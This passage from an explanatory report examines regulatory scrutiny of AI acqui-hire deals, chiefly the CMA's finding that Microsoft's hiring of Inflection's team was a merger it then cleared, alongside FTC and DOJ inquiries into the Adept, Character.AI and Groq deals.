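In early June 2024 the Wall Street Journal, citing one unnamed person and documents it had obtained, reported that the FTC was investigating the Inflection deal. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2024), which relayed the report, the agency had subpoenaed Microsoft and Inflection for documents going back two years. It wanted to know how and why they had negotiated the deal, and whether Microsoft had designed it to gain control of Inflection without a review.

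In a statement added to Neowin's *The FTC has reportedly started an antitrust probe of Microsoft's deal*, Microsoft said it took its duty to report transactions under the HSR Act seriously and was confident it had complied. It did not explain why it had no duty to file. If the FTC disagreed, it could seek a fine or a suspension of the deal during a full investigation, according to Kiplinger's *Microsoft AI Startup Deal Investigated by FTC*. By then, little was left to suspend because nearly all of Inflection's staff had already moved.

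The FTC is not known to have sued, settled or closed the inquiry. American authorities can drop an investigation without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show whether the FTC was inclined to act.

The Inflection inquiry is separate from a broader FTC investigation into whether Microsoft illegally monopolises parts of business computing. GeekWire reported on both in June 2024. According to Fortune (2025), the FTC demanded records of Microsoft's AI operations going back to 2016 for the broader case, and its staff kept working on it under Andrew Ferguson, the chair appointed by President Trump. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reports that the agency had sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors by February 2026. Progress in the broader case is not evidence that the FTC has reached a view on Inflection.

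### How the CMA found a merger

Companies do not have to report mergers in advance in the UK, so Microsoft had not avoided a required filing there. CMA staff who monitor deals identified this one themselves. The CMA opened its formal inquiry on 16 July 2024, ended it on 4 September and published the full decision on 24 October, according to its case page, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024).

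The CMA can review a completed deal only if it is a relevant merger situation, which has three conditions:

- Two or more enterprises have ceased to be distinct, meaning that they have come under common ownership or control.
- Either the target's UK turnover is large enough, or the two enterprises together supply at least 25% of some good or service in the UK and the deal adds to that share.
- The CMA acts within four months of the deal's completion or of the main facts becoming public, whichever is later, though it can extend this deadline.

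The main dispute was over the first condition. UK law defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so the CMA only had to show that Microsoft had gained control of part of what Inflection used to do, not of the company itself. But a collection of "bare assets" is not an enterprise. In a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance, the UK Supreme Court distinguished buying a business from acquiring what the buyer could have got on the open market by hiring people and buying equipment separately.

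Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. It said that the employees had each chosen to resign, and that Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology and could do what it liked with them. Microsoft also argued that Inflection's consumer and business work were inseparable, since the chatbot demonstrated the technology and business customers were supposed to pay for it. Microsoft said it had not carried on this combined business.

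The CMA rejected the argument in four steps:

1. Before the deal, Inflection was mainly a team building a personal AI for consumers. Its plans for business customers were at an early stage.
2. Almost all of that team moved to Microsoft with its collective know-how. AI products quickly become obsolete, so the people able to develop the next version are the core of the business. The CMA considered this enough for an enterprise even without the licence, which strengthened the finding.
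3. The team was worth more together than its members would have been separately. It arrived with established projects, priorities and ways of working, and could start on Microsoft's products immediately.
4. The team continued at least Inflection's consumer work inside Microsoft. Since part of a business's activities is enough, it did not matter that the plans for business customers stayed behind.

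The separate resignations did not change this result. Microsoft made its job offers only after Inflection had agreed to waive its claims over the hiring, and the CMA looked at the "economic reality" that the core of the team had moved. For the fourth step, the CMA relied on Microsoft's board papers and on what Suleyman told Inflection's staff on the day of the announcement. It removed those passages from the published text, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the work at Microsoft followed Inflection's earlier plans.

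The Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), had urged the CMA not to intervene. ITIF's *Comments to the UK Competition and Markets Authority Regarding Microsoft and Inflection* argued that the two companies were still distinct, with separate governance and no common control. It described the licence as a routine transaction and the hiring as a sign of a competitive labour market.

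The CMA applied the test to activities, not to companies as ITIF does in its first point. It defined the target as the assets Microsoft had acquired and treated what remained of Inflection as a third party, so the remaining company's independence did not stop the deal from meeting the test.

The CMA accepted that employers compete hard for AI staff, and that Microsoft's willingness to hire people individually fitted with this. But it thought Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting in that market. ITIF found it ironic that the FTC was banning non-compete agreements to let employees move freely while the CMA was treating their movement as a possible harm. However, the CMA was reviewing the agreement between Microsoft and Inflection, and it did not stop anyone from changing jobs.

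ITIF's remaining objection was that the CMA should defer to American regulators because both companies were American. The UK test has no exception for foreign companies, and Pi had British users. American regulators are not known to have published any findings on the deal.

The CMA's finding looks weaker on the second condition. Inflection did not meet the turnover test, so the CMA used shares of UK web visits to 14 chatbots in February 2024. Inflection's Pi and Microsoft's Copilot each had between 0 and 5%, so together they fell short of the required 25%. The CMA reached 60–70% by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft objected that it had gained no share, since Pi and its users had stayed with Inflection. The CMA replied that the former Inflection team was now supplying the same kind of service through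 Copilot, and that Pi's share just before the deal was the best available measure of what the team brought.

The CMA has wide discretion in choosing such measures, so this was probably lawful. But under the rules then in force, a buyer with no stake in a leading chatbot might have made the same deal and escaped review. The CMA (2025) later decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. The two decisions are compatible, because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, which dates from 2019, can count toward Microsoft's share even if there was no recent change of control to investigate.

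No court has tested the CMA's finding, and Microsoft had little reason to appeal once it had won clearance. At this first stage, the CMA only had to believe that a relevant merger situation "is or may be" present. Even so, the decision is the best official support for the view that the Inflection deal was a merger in substance. It does not show that Microsoft circumvented British law, since the CMA did review the deal. It also does not settle the question under US merger law, which has no equivalent rule about part of a business's activities.

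The CMA's decision also found that internal documents supported Microsoft's stated reasons for the deal "to an extent" and that some indicated additional motivations. The published text omits those motivations, so readers can't tell whether avoiding merger review was one of them.

### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA next considered whether there was a realistic prospect that the deal would substantially lessen competition. If it had found one, the deal could have gone to a longer second investigation. The CMA looked at two worldwide markets, consumer chatbots and the AI models they run on. In each, it used conditions before the deal as the baseline, so the clearance did not depend on a claim that Inflection was about to fail.

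Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots by UK visits and was far smaller than the ninth. Its share stayed broadly flat between January and April 2024, while many competitors' visits grew. These figures covered only websites, leaving out visits through apps, and the CMA did not give them much weight on their own. But the other evidence agreed with them:

- **Microsoft's documents.** Only a few mentioned Inflection, although Microsoft regularly monitored other competitors. The CMA found no sign that Microsoft was responding to Inflection's plans.
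- **Competitors.** Some called Inflection one of many AI companies, and others did not know it well enough to comment. The CMA concluded that it was "a peripheral competitor".
- **Possible business customers.** Inflection had held early talks with some. One told the CMA that competitors could offer comparable qualities, such as personality, and another saw nothing that made Inflection stand out.

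Inflection's best claim to be different was Pi's emotional intelligence. There was no objective way to measure it, and several competitors said they were not focusing on it or that other chatbots had it too, though some expected it to become more important. The CMA thought competitors could easily copy Inflection's features if users came to value them.

A small startup can matter to competition if it is likely to grow, and the CMA does not have to prove that a new product would have succeeded before finding harm to innovation. Inflection's model performed about as well as many competitors' on standard tests, and two competitors named its engineers and managers as its main strength. The CMA accepted that the team was talented but found that Inflection would probably have struggled to win customers and carry out its plans. That finding is consistent with calling the team an enterprise, which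 can be of any size and need not be a strong competitor.

The CMA's clearance is substantial evidence against the claim that Microsoft removed an important rival. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's in this part of the analysis too, which made Microsoft look as powerful as possible, and it still found no realistic prospect of harm. But both of its theories of harm concerned the loss of Inflection as a competitor. It did not examine whether hiring Inflection's team strengthened Microsoft's position across AI, which is closer to Stoller's concern about concentrated power.

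### Amazon–Adept and Google–Character.AI

On 11 July 2024, two weeks after the Adept deal, Senators Wyden, Warren and Welch wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department about it. Within a week, Fortune, citing Reuters, reported that the FTC was asking questions about the deal. In a letter of 4 February 2026, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal called this an informal inquiry and said the 2024 letter had prompted it (U.S. Senate, 2026). They mentioned no result. The timing is consistent with their claim, but the FTC had been investigating the Inflection deal since at least early June 2024 and may have looked into the Adept deal without the letter.

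Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was investigating Google's deal with Character.AI. In their February 2026 letter, U.S. senators wrote that the department "is currently probing" whether Google broke antitrust law and whether the companies structured the deal to avoid scrutiny. Their only citation for this is the Bloomberg article, which was more than eight months old, so they may not have had newer information.

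Officials found the deals suspicious enough to ask about, but their inquiries do not show that either company evaded the law. The lack of a known result does not clear the companies.

The CMA's figures suggest that Character.AI was a more significant competitor than Inflection. It had 5–10% of UK chatbot visits in early 2024, and the CMA named it among the companies that put competitive pressure on Inflection. Google's chatbot had 10–20%, so their combined share was between 15% and 30%. Google's deal might therefore have passed the 25% test without counting a partner's product. The CMA would have had more trouble showing that Google acquired an enterprise, because Character.AI kept most of its staff and its whole chatbot business.

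### From Ferguson's statement to the Groq investigation

Ferguson discussed such deals on the record in January 2026, nineteen months after the first reports about Inflection. The FTC was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to make sure they did not evade merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) adds that the agency was looking at whether companies had to report the deals and whether some had broken the rule against structuring a transaction to avoid filing. Ferguson said no "one-size-fits-all rule" could settle when a company must report such a deal.

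In the same interview, Ferguson said that technology companies no longer needed creative workarounds such as acqui-hires to complete their deals, according to the summary of Bloomberg's *FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson Talks Acquihires* (2026). This implies that he saw at least some of the earlier deals as workarounds, but the FTC has not formally found that they were. At the time there was little public guidance or litigation on such deals in AI, according to an article on Mondaq.

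The senators' February letter urged both agencies to block or reverse any of the deals that broke antitrust law. The largest deal by then was Nvidia's with Groq, which designs inference chips, used to run AI models after training. On 24 December 2025 Nvidia announced a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology. It also hired Groq's president, its founder Jonathan Ross, and other staff. The senators put the price at $20 billion and Reuters at $17 billion. Even the lower figure is more than four times the reported payments in the three 2024 deals combined.

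Warren and Blumenthal argued against this deal in a letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 19 March (U.S. Senate, 2026). They wrote that Nvidia controlled roughly 90% of the market for high-end data centre graphics processors, the chips that run most advanced AI, and that Groq offered a cheaper and more efficient way to run models. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Groq's chips, but the talks ended after Nvidia's deal, and OpenAI later agreed to use Nvidia's inference capacity instead. The senators asked why Nvidia had not bought Groq outright, whether it had wanted to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and what share of Groq's staff it was hiring.

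If these reports are right, the argument that a rival disappeared is much stronger for Groq than for Inflection. The CMA found competitors who barely knew Inflection and potential customers who saw nothing special in it. Groq was in talks with OpenAI, one of the world's largest buyers of computing power. But the senators were making a case from press reports, and OpenAI could have had other reasons for choosing Nvidia.

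The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq became public on 9 September 2026, when the New York Times reported it, citing two unnamed people. The department had opened the investigation soon after the deal and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). An Nvidia spokesperson called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed", one that promoted innovation and rewarded entrepreneurs. Stanciuc points out that the spokesperson defended the result of the deal without explaining why it took that form.

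Stanciuc expects Nvidia to argue in its defence that the licence is non-exclusive, that Groq still exists and that its engineers are free to work elsewhere. The same was true of Inflection, but the CMA still found a merger. The Justice Department has to apply American law, under which those facts may be harder to overcome. In September 2026 the investigation was still open. The department could seek fines if it finds wrongdoing, but it is unlikely to force Nvidia to unwind the deal.
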